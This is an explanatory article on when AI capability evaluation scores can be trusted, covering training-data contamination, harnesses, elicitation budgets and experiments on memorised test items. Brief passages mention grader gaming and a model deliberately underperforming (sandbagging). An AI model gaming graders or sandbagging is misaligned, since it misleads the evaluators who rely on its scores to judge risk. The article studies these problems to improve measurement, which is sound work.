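# When an AI capability evaluation is valid: assumptions about training data, tools and test scale

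## What a capability score takes for granted

A capability evaluation is a test used to infer what an AI system can or cannot do. Developers run such tests before they release a system, and government institutes and independent researchers run others. The evaluator usually sets the system tasks, marks the answers and reports the percentage it got right. A buyer may read that percentage as a measure of usefulness, and a safety team may read it as a measure of risk if the tasks are dangerous. Whether either reading is correct depends on how the developer trained the system and how the evaluator tested it, and readers can't learn either from the percentage alone.

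### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of the systems evaluated are large language models, which are programs that produce text. A developer builds one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the program predicts the next word well. This first stage, called pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In later stages, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for successful attempts at tasks. Test material can enter the training data at any stage. The model's training cutoff is the date after which no material entered the training data.

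A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would help little. In other benchmarks, the model must write working software, and a scoring program called the grader runs checks on it.

A model by itself only turns text into text. To search the web, run code or try again after a failure, it needs a harness, the surrounding software that comprises prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. The evaluator also sets a budget for each task, which limits the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), attempts, time and money the system may use. Evaluators differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. The same model may score differently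 if any of these change, so *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of contamination in benchmarks, treats a score as the joint product of at least five things: the system, the harness, the elicitation budget, the population sampled, and whether the training data overlapped with the test. It criticizes the current practice of publishing only the model and the score.

Benchmarks came out of an older kind of machine learning, in which a researcher split one body of data in two, trained a program on one part and tested it on the other. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the convention to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted it. Because the researcher had split the data, they knew that none of the test had been used in training. A developer who trains on a large part of the public internet has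 made no such split, so the training data may include any benchmark published there.

The first worry is exposure, which occurs when test items, their answers or close variants appear in any stage of a model's training. Contamination is a wider term for any information about the answers that reaches the model, in training or during the test, by a route other than the capability claimed. For example, a system with web access may find a posted solution instead of working one out (answer lookup). A related fault is grader gaming, in which the system gets credit from the scoring program without doing the intended task.

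### Validity belongs to the inference

Psychologists faced the gap between a score and the attribute it is meant to measure long before anyone tested a language model. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term "construct" for a postulated attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that nobody can observe directly. To defend a test of a construct, an investigator has to state a network of laws that ties it to observable things, derive predictions and check them. The checks test an interpretation of the score. "One does not validate a test," they wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." The same test may therefore support one inference but not another.

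They also discussed coaching, and their reasoning applies almost unchanged to exposure. If coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, but is a poor measure if only the score rises. Similarly, when a model's score rises after it has trained on material close to the test, we need to check whether its performance on fresh tasks of the same kind rises too.

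Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a property of what a score means, and a score depends on the test items, the people who respond and the context of the assessment. A test can be too narrow for the construct it is meant to measure, or something unrelated to the construct can affect the scores. For example, heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge add irrelevant difficulty and make poor readers' scores invalidly low. If a musician already knows the piece in a sight-reading exam, the score is invalidly high because of irrelevant easiness. A model that has trained on the test items has a similar advantage, while a model that must do long calculations without a calculator in a test of its grasp of physics has a disadvantage like the poor reader's.

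The practical procedure comes from Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. An evaluator writes out the inferences that lead from the responses to the claim, lists the assumptions each one needs, and asks how plausible those assumptions are. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. The objection has some force for AI. Whether a score shows that a system can write working attack software is a matter of evidence about the system, but whether the developer should then withhold the system also depends on who would use it and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

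In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) applied this tradition to AI evaluation. They separate claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly (accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook), from claims about a construct (mathematical reasoning). If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it takes little further evidence to infer that it can also solve textbook linear algebra, but much more to infer that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

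Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their worked example. Claiming that a system can answer multiple-choice science questions of this sort requires evidence that the items cover the field and that the result carries over to other settings. Predicting performance on a different measure, such as doctoral qualifying exams, requires evidence that GPQA scores correlate with scores on that measure. The researchers found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark. A claim about general reasoning also requires separating reasoning from memorised knowledge. When a test cannot support a broad claim, they advise looking for a narrower one that it can support. But if the system has already seen the questions, even the narrowest useful claim is in doubt, because its accuracy on them is a poor guide even to its accuracy on new questions by the same writers.

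Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, go a step further back. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability, they argue, already has a theory of what being capable consists in, usually an unstated one. Averaging right answers corresponds to classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to θ. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school tests, treats ability as a hidden quantity instead. With a single ability θ, the probability of a right answer to item i is σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the item's difficulty, aᵢ measures how strongly success on the item depends on ability, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Two systems with the same percentage of right answers can then differ in estimated ability, because the estimate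 depends on which items they got right.

Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question, and found that the choice of theory affected the results. The two theories mostly ranked the models alike, but one model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with the easier questions. Results differed more between theories that break ability into separate skills. When models did badly at recommending films, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation under one such theory. Under another, which included world knowledge as a separate skill, weak world knowledge explained much of the poor performance, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

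The formula above has a deeper problem for AI systems because their errors are often systematic, shifting with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each such influence, and a longer test given under the same conditions will not average these terms away. They also consider the reply that benchmarks are engineering tools, good enough if they are quick and roughly track usefulness. That seems right for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but it no longer holds when someone else reads the score as a measure of what the model can do.

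### Can, cannot, better than

People draw three kinds of conclusion from capability scores, and the assumptions bear on each of them differently.

"The system can do X" may mean that it does X sometimes or that it does X reliably. One genuine success is enough to show that it does X sometimes. That may be all that matters to a criminal who can try a hundred times and recognise a success, but an employer needs to know how often the system succeeds.

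Taken literally, "the system cannot do X" is a claim about every prompt, tool, budget and number of attempts, but the evaluator tried only a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and the prompt, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a negative result can mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment failed to test the prediction properly. With AI systems, the third explanation is nearly always plausible. It is more defensible to say that the system failed at X with the tools, budget and amount of elicitation used in the test.

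The claim "system A is better at X than system B" requires no absolute measure of ability, but it does require that the two systems were tested on equal terms and that the difference between their scores is larger than chance would explain. Many publications do not check whether it is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review by Bean and colleagues, in which 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

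### Which way the score errs

Jo and Wilson's idea of adding terms to the formula gives a compact way to follow the errors. Let ability stand for the share of tasks of this kind that the system would solve by legitimate means, with the tools and budget that the claim supposes. Let L be what exposure, answer lookup and grader gaming add to the score, and W what missing tools, a small budget or weak elicitation take away. Then:

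score = ability + L − W + ε

Usually neither L nor W is negative. If nothing leaked, L is zero and ability is at least as high as the score, give or take chance. The score is then a floor, and a claim about what the system can do is safe. If the system had everything the claim supposes, W is zero and ability is no higher than the score. The score is then a ceiling, which supports a claim about what the system cannot do under those conditions. When both terms are unknown, the score is neither a floor nor a ceiling.

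So leaked test data threatens claims that a model can do a task, and missing tools threaten claims that it cannot. Research on the two problems has tended to be separate. *Benchmark Contamination* observes that papers on contamination, published at language-processing and machine-learning venues, and papers on elicitation, published at AI safety venues, rarely cite one another. Even an uncontaminated score can be impossible to interpret if nobody reported the harness or the budget.

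For a comparison the two formulas have to be subtracted:

score A − score B = (ability A − ability B) + (L_A − L_B) − (W_A − W_B) + error

The unwanted terms cancel only if they are equal for both models. Even if both developers trained on the test items, the items may appear once in one model's training data and many times in the other's. Comparisons over time are particularly prone to this problem because a newer model usually has a later training cutoff, which gives an old public benchmark more time to enter its training data. Evaluators may well run the newer model in a better harness too. Both effects favor the newer model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that apparent progress on a contaminated benchmark diverges from progress in the underlying skill. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that a slightly lower score may deserve more trust than a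 higher one if it depends less on contamination.

L and W do not always have their usual signs. Training on a wrong answer key can teach a model the wrong answer, and a search tool can lead it to miss a question it would have got right alone. W also depends on the claim being made, because the claim determines what counts as missing. Messick made the same point about the reading demands in a test, which are no longer irrelevant if the job requires reading as well as subject knowledge. Similarly, a test without code execution leaves out nothing relevant to a claim about unaided mental arithmetic, but it leaves out a good deal if the claim is about what a person could do with the model and an ordinary laptop.

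### What survives when an assumption fails

A failed assumption removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A model trained on the answers to a chemistry test may still be excellent at chemistry, but its score on that test is not evidence that it is.

Some conclusions hold even when an assumption fails, because the failure made the observed result less likely. If a system had seen an item and its solution and still got it wrong, the exposure should have helped, so the wrong answer is evidence that the system cannot solve the item in that setup. That evidence is weak if the grader rejects correct answers or the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Likewise, solving a problem with no tools and a small budget is stronger evidence of ability than solving it with more help, unless the answer came from the training data.

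Part of a benchmark may also remain usable when the whole is not. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, exposure makes an item less able to distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones, and much of the information left in an ageing benchmark comes from items that are still difficult and uncontaminated. An evaluator who can identify those items can report results on them separately.

### A score of 80%, read four ways

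Suppose a benchmark has 200 programming problems with free-form answers, so guessing adds almost nothing. System A solves 160 of them, or 80%, and System B solves 140, or 70%. For System A, the standard error from chance alone is about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. We want to know how well each system solves such problems with code execution and an hour of working time per problem. The table shows what the scores allow us to conclude about such problems, subject to chance error.

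| What held during training and testing | A can | A cannot | A is better than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak; tools and time as in the claim | Solve about 80% | Solve many more than 80% in this setup | Yes, if B had the same conditions |
| Possible leak; tools and time as in the claim | No floor from the total score | Solve many more than 80% in this setup | Only if the leak helped both equally |
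| No leak; no code execution, five minutes each | Solve at least 80% | No ceiling for the equipped system | Yes for the restricted setup; open for the equipped one |
| Possible leak; no code execution, five minutes each | No floor from the total score | No ceiling for the equipped system; at most about 80% in the restricted setup | Neither setup, unless the leak helped both equally |

An evaluator can conclude more from the row with a possible leak and full equipment if they know when the problems were published. Suppose 100 of them were public before A's training cutoff and 100 appeared afterwards, and A solved 95 of the older problems and 65 of the newer ones. If A could not look up answers during the test and the newer problems are typical of the kind the claim is about, 65% is a fair estimate of what A can do. The margin is wider, about nine points either way, because the estimate uses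 only half the items. The five older problems that A failed are evidence that it can't solve them, even with any help from training. The 30-point gap is more ambiguous, because it could come from exposure to the older problems or from the newer ones being harder. Deciding between these explanations depends on how much a model gains from having seen a test item before.

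## How test items in the training data raise a score

Training on test items could by itself produce a gap of 30 points. Researchers who planted test questions in training data have measured gains ranging from too small to tell from chance to more than 40 points. The size of the gain depends mainly on how many times the model trained on each item, what kind of answer the test requires, and how much other training came afterwards.

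### How the items get in

Test items are most likely to enter the training data by accident during pretraining. People copy public benchmarks into code repositories, often with the official solutions next to the questions, and model developers collect those repositories along with the rest of the web. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that test problems reached Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way, through GitHub.

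Test questions can also enter the training data at the next stage, fine-tuning, through the example answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, point out that competition on public leaderboards gives developers a motive to put them there. A developer only has to get a stronger model to write solutions to the benchmark's questions and then train on them.

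In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a question and a rule for checking the final answer, but no solution. A model can still learn the answer to a test item this way, but only after getting the item right by itself.

Some developers also add instruction data (questions or requests paired with answers) to the last part of pretraining. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in the *Index SLM Technical Report* that developers rarely state in public reports whether they do this. They cite an earlier observation, from a report on the Skywork model, that some models appeared to have trained on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, possibly including its test questions.

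### One equation, three unknowns

Suppose that a model saw a share e of the test items in training. Let p be its accuracy on the items it did not see and q its accuracy on those it did. Its score S is then a mixture of the two:

S = (1 − e)p + eq

If the model saw 30% of the items, solves half of the unseen ones and solves 90% of the seen ones, then S = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. Someone who takes 62% as the model's accuracy on new problems overestimates it by 12 points. That excess is L, the amount that a leak adds to a score:

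L = S − p = e(q − p)

The evaluator observes only S, and many combinations of the other three quantities produce the same S. If q is 0.9, a score of 0.62 could come from a model that was trained on none of the test items and solves 62% of new ones, a model that was trained on half of them and solves 34% of new ones, or a model that was trained on 60% of them and solves only 20% of new ones.

Knowing e narrows the range of possible values for p even if q is unknown. Since q cannot exceed 1, p is at least (S − e)/(1 − e). If exposure did not lower the score, p is also at most S. For a score of 0.62 with 30% of the items seen, these bounds put p between 0.46 and 0.62.

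The formula also assumes that the seen and unseen items are equally hard. The items that people copy most often may be easier or more familiar, and then part of q − p is not caused by exposure. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which items a model will see.

### How many copies it takes

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text and inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks at random positions. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and included each of the others between 4 and 144 times. The table below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount called Chinchilla-optimal after the model whose developers recommended it.

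| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

If the largest model had seen 30% of a benchmark's items four times in training, it would score 56.7% instead of 52.1%. If it had seen them 144 times, it would score 65.1%. Larger models gained more from a few copies. Four copies raised accuracy on the copied items by about 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the largest. The effect of a single copy was harder to study because, in preliminary runs, it was often only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

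In these multiple-choice tests, the model only had to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, which takes less memorising than writing out a whole solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied the memorising of whole solutions in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require a worked solution. Its test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens.

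Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and each added copy replaced an equal amount of web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, whereas Bordt and colleagues had put questions copied different numbers of times into the same training run. Separate models make a cleaner comparison, but training so many takes more compute, so the models were small. The researchers also had to get the scoring software corrected because it rejected about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions.

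Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test scored close to zero, about the same as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum, but 100 copies are a large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model. The gains were pure memorisation, since they disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

### What a single copy does

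A score near zero does not mean that the smaller doses had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each correct next token. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve to the losses of the different models:

loss(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the computation used for pretraining, and C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss falls as C grows. With unlimited computation, the last term shrinks to zero and leaves E, the irreducible error. With no copies of the test, E was 3.594, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% for a typical correct token. With 316 copies, E was 0.0347, which corresponds to about 97%.

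Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test set reached a loss below 3.594. If the fitted curve holds, no amount of computation spent on the uncontaminated text could match the effect of including the test set once.

This result applies only to loss, and the models with one copy still solved almost none of the problems. It also extrapolates to unlimited computation from a curve fitted to five small models. A much larger model may learn enough mathematics from clean text to reach a loss below the fitted limit.

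### Why long answers are hard to recite

A memorised solution helps only if the model can reproduce it, which depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always produces the most probable token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it assigns. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test items, but cut those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40.

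Longer solutions are harder to reproduce from memory because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the model reproduces 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time and 400 tokens less than 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

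In reality the chance of an error changes along the way, since the more of a memorised text the model has produced, the easier the next token is to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at position t usually follows E + A·t^(−α), with E, A and α fitted separately for each model. Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

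If E is clearly above zero, P falls exponentially with length and the model almost never completes a long solution. If E is about zero and α is below 1, P falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is about zero and α is above 1, the model's certainty grows faster than errors accumulate, so P levels off and the model can reproduce solutions of any length. A higher temperature lowers the effective value of α, which is why a model can reproduce long solutions at temperature 0 but fail at temperature 1.

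For models this small, sampling at a high temperature and requiring long answers remove much of the score gain from training on test items. A larger model might memorize only the final answer and derive the steps itself, and these experiments do not cover that case.

### Exposure when the model could only guess

Pretraining a large model just to plant test items in its data is very expensive. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) instead took two already trained models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and trained adapters (small sets of extra parameters attached to a model).

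Singh built 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half in Python and half in SQLite, a database system. Each task shows an arbitrary key and four possible values. A private list determines which value goes with the key, and nothing in the task reveals the answer. A program inserts the model's choice into code and runs the code on hidden test cases. Singh kept only tasks in which exactly one of the four values passes every case.

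For each model and language, adapter A trained on the answers to half of the families and adapter B on the answers to the other half. Every family therefore has one adapter that trained on its answer and one that did not. Both adapters attempt the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cannot explain a gap between their scores.

Without exposure, accuracy was within half a percentage point of 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With exposure, Mistral reached 28.1% on SQLite and 31.9% on Python, while Gemma reached 35.7% on SQLite and 29.2% on Python. The gains ranged from 3.2 to 10.7 points, and all four 95% intervals exclude zero. The larger model gained more than the smaller one in only one of the two languages. Unlike the gains on MATH, these persisted when Singh reworded the tasks.

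The gains are modest, given that each answer appeared 64 times in training. If the adapters guessed whenever they didn't recall an answer, each recalled only about 4% to 14% of the answers.

Because the model started at chance, the effect is easy to isolate but hard to apply to ordinary benchmarks. A model that can already solve some of the items benefits from exposure only on the rest. Recalling 14% of the answers adds about 10.7 points if the model starts at 25%, but only about 2.8 points if it starts at 80% and recalls easy and hard items equally often. On the other hand, an arbitrary pairing of keys and values may be harder to learn than a solution that fits with mathematics the model already knows. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs, and the experiment does not cover exposure in pretraining. These results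 therefore do not justify subtracting 3 or 11 points from another model's score.

### When later training washes exposure out

Bordt and colleagues also showed that seeing test questions early in a long training run may not raise the score. They trained a model of 124 million parameters on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with all the test questions inserted between 1 and 2 times the optimal amount. At 3 times the optimal amount, accuracy was still higher on the inserted questions, however many copies the model had seen. By 7 times the optimal amount, they found no remaining difference, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

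They then tried a larger model, OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through pretraining raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, and the other two kept a gain of about 2 points.

Developers commonly train well past the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so these conditions are realistic. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times that amount. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same tendency on MATH when they extended training with fresh text to as much as 16 times the original length. The extra text lowered the test loss for models with little or no exposure to the test and raised it for heavily exposed ones. The number of copies of the test at which the effect reversed fell from 32 for the smallest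 model to one for the model with 93 million parameters. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems similarly lowered the test loss for models exposed to fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those exposed to more. If test performance falls after fine-tuning, the model may therefore have forgotten memorised solutions.

Models forget test items partly because of weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. Each step multiplies the direct contribution of all earlier updates by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of an update, and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, about 74% of an update's contribution remains after 10,000 further steps and about 5% after 100,000. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot test items faster than this calculation implies. Schaeffer and colleagues trained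 without weight decay, so their models may have retained test items for longer than a typical commercial model would.

A model also needs new training data to forget test items completely. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of having seen the test items stopped falling before it reached zero. They also found that copies of test items spread evenly through training raised accuracy more than copies bunched near the beginning or the end. Copies scattered across the web would probably be spread through training in the same way.

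Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, spread copies of test items through the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training run used seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Four copies raised the score by only about one point, but 144 copies raised it by 19. A long training run can therefore make a few copies harmless, but not the many copies of a widely reposted benchmark.

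### Exposure late in training

Training on new data can remove the effect of exposure to test items only if it happens after the exposure. Using the weight-decay calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimated that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10% of its pretraining data and OLMo-7B the first 40%. Test items in the remaining 90% and 60% could still raise a score, and the experiments did not cover fine-tuning.

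Li and colleagues at Bilibili showed how much the data at the end of pretraining can affect test scores. They started two training runs from the same partly trained model of 1.9 billion parameters and lowered the learning rate in both over the final 50,000 steps. The only difference was that one run included 7% instruction data. That run scored 51.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, while the other scored 43.8%. On GSM8K, the run with instruction data scored 28.9% and the other 12.8%.

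The instruction data may not have contained any test items. It may have taught the model how to answer exam questions, or given it practice at similar problems. The effect also varied by test. The score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose plausible endings for short passages, fell from 63.2% to 57.8%. As with Cronbach and Meehl's coached pupils, only new questions could show whether the data improved a real skill. Either way, if a model trained with such data ranks above one trained without it, the ranking may reflect the last few weeks of data selection more than any other difference between the models.

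Wang and colleagues added real test items late in training. They fine-tuned two models on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, either with no test questions or with half the questions from six science and mathematics benchmarks. Some of the models then went through reinforcement learning on clean questions. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Reinforcement learning on clean data | No test items in fine-tuning | Half the test items in fine-tuning | Gain in points |
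|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 38.4 | 47.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 40.5 | 45.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 33.3 | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 35.4 | 41.7 | 6.3 |

Half the items were seen, so a gain of 8.8 points in the total score implies that q exceeds p by nearly 18 points, assuming the unseen half did not benefit. Clean reinforcement learning removed only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points remained for Qwen, but they compared the exposed model with one that had received no reinforcement learning. The remaining gain is 5.0 points when the models compared have had the same later training.

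Scores did not rise significantly when test questions entered training only through reinforcement learning. Those runs were short, so longer ones might give a different result. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning four models that were already good at reasoning on the test items, as a last step, raised their average scores by between 2.7 and 11.8 points. These averages are fairly noisy, since two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

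This doesn't contradict Bordt and colleagues, because the clean reinforcement learning was brief and involved far less than several times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text. But their result is no reassurance about a model whose developer fine-tuned it on test items at the end of training, because no later training could make it forget them.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which items the model had seen, but Wu and colleagues had to infer this from what the models wrote. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

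A fluent model could guess the end of some problems, but the Qwen model completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. It completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and none from the 2025 one. So e varies between benchmarks for the same model, and it is probably above one half for MATH-500. If e were 0.55, a score of 0.62 would be compatible with any p between 0.16 and 0.62. The completions cannot narrow this range, because a model may have memorized a problem that it could also solve without having seen it.

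This exposure had already confused research on training methods. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect and traced much of the rise to question format. The Qwen base models do worse on questions in the standard chat format, and the training mostly raised their scores to the level they could already reach without that format.

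To find out whether memorised problems explained the rest, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve solutions it had memorised in pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. But random rewards also did little or nothing for Llama on MATH-500, as one would expect if the gain depended on having seen the problems before.

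## Private, new and generated tests, and what each leaves open

Wu and colleagues could separate improvement from recall only by generating problems the Qwen models could not have seen. Evaluators also try to prevent exposure by keeping test items private, checking the documents behind the items, or writing items after a model's training cutoff. Each method blocks one way information about the answers can enter the training data but leaves others open.

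*Benchmark Contamination* sorts leaks by which remedies fail to prevent them. A model may train on the item itself, on a document that the item's writer used, on news of a later event that revealed the answer, or on so many similar problems that the pattern is familiar. It may also find the answer during the test, which no control over training data can prevent. The scheme comes from an argument about what training data can contain, and nobody has yet tried it on a broad set of documented leaks.

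### Private items written from public documents

Web crawlers cannot copy an unpublished test. Keeping a test private also keeps translations and rewordings of its items out of the training data, and training on rewordings can raise a score too. *Benchmark Contamination* cites a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score to GPT-4's level.

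Keeping a test private does not keep the documents its items are based on out of a model's training data. For example, a team might write a private test of clinical genomics in which each item describes a patient and asks which gene causes the disease. If the team takes the patients from published case reports, which ordinary web crawls include, a model can name the gene because it trained on the report, without weighing the evidence. The test has this flaw from the start. Tests in law and cybersecurity have the same problem, because experts usually have to establish the right answer in public before anyone can write an item about it.

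Occasionally a document reveals the test data themselves. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes an earthquake-prediction contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A research paper had described the contest's private test data, with summary statistics and a graph, and a few teams found the paper and used it.

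An evaluator can respond by using only unpublished sources, or by writing items that require the system to combine several documents. Whether either step is necessary depends on the claim. FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, permits published sources. In the runs that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes, models were allowed to search the web and look up mathematics papers, as working mathematicians do. In the genomics test, by contrast, the claim is about diagnosing new patients, for whom no case report exists, so recalling old reports inflates the score.

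### Checked sources and later discoveries

An evaluator may check that an item's source documents don't contain the answer but overlook a later document that does. Suppose the genomics team uses only evidence from before 2020 and asks which gene will turn out to cause a disease. If researchers identified the gene in 2023 and the model's training data run to 2025, the model can recall the discovery. A search for overlapping text will not find this leak because the item's wording is new. Forecasting tests and tests built from historical code are prone to the same problem.

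While assembling a set of unsolved research problems, Epoch AI accepted one problem but removed it when mathematicians published a solution, according to its *About FrontierMath*. If the problem had stayed in the set, a model trained after the solution was published could have scored by reproducing that solution.

The usual remedy is to use only items whose answers nobody knew at the model's training cutoff. The evaluator then has to trust the developer's stated cutoff, which outsiders generally cannot verify. The cutoff also has to cover every stage of training. If a developer pretrains a model on text up to January and fine-tunes it on examples written in June, an item from March may not be new to the model.

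### New items and familiar problems

A private or newly written test item may still closely resemble something in the training data. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Many programmers who have never heard of MBPP have written such a function, so the training data would probably contain near copies even if MBPP's writers had kept the exercise private or written it last week.

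Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for near copies of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They counted a training example as a near copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text.

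The search program first turned every training example and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and ranked the examples by their similarity to each item. For MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, a language model then judged 100 of the closest matches in each of five training datasets. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

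Every MBPP item and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one near copy. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they examined only the closest matches and the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of near copy.

That reasoning leaves out false alarms. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not near copies. The recheck should have removed many of these errors, but an item counts as copied if even one of its 100 matches passes. If 1% of the pairs that were not near copies still passed, and the errors were independent, about 63% of items without a near copy would appear to have one. The MBPP result hardly depends on this, since about 40% of the closest matches to MBPP items were near copies. For CodeForces, a safer figure is 28.4%, the share of problems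 whose single closest match was a near copy.

Developers try to filter test items out of their training data, mostly by looking for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the near copies they had found. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, matches runs of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces near copies and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

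The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

### How much near copies raise a score

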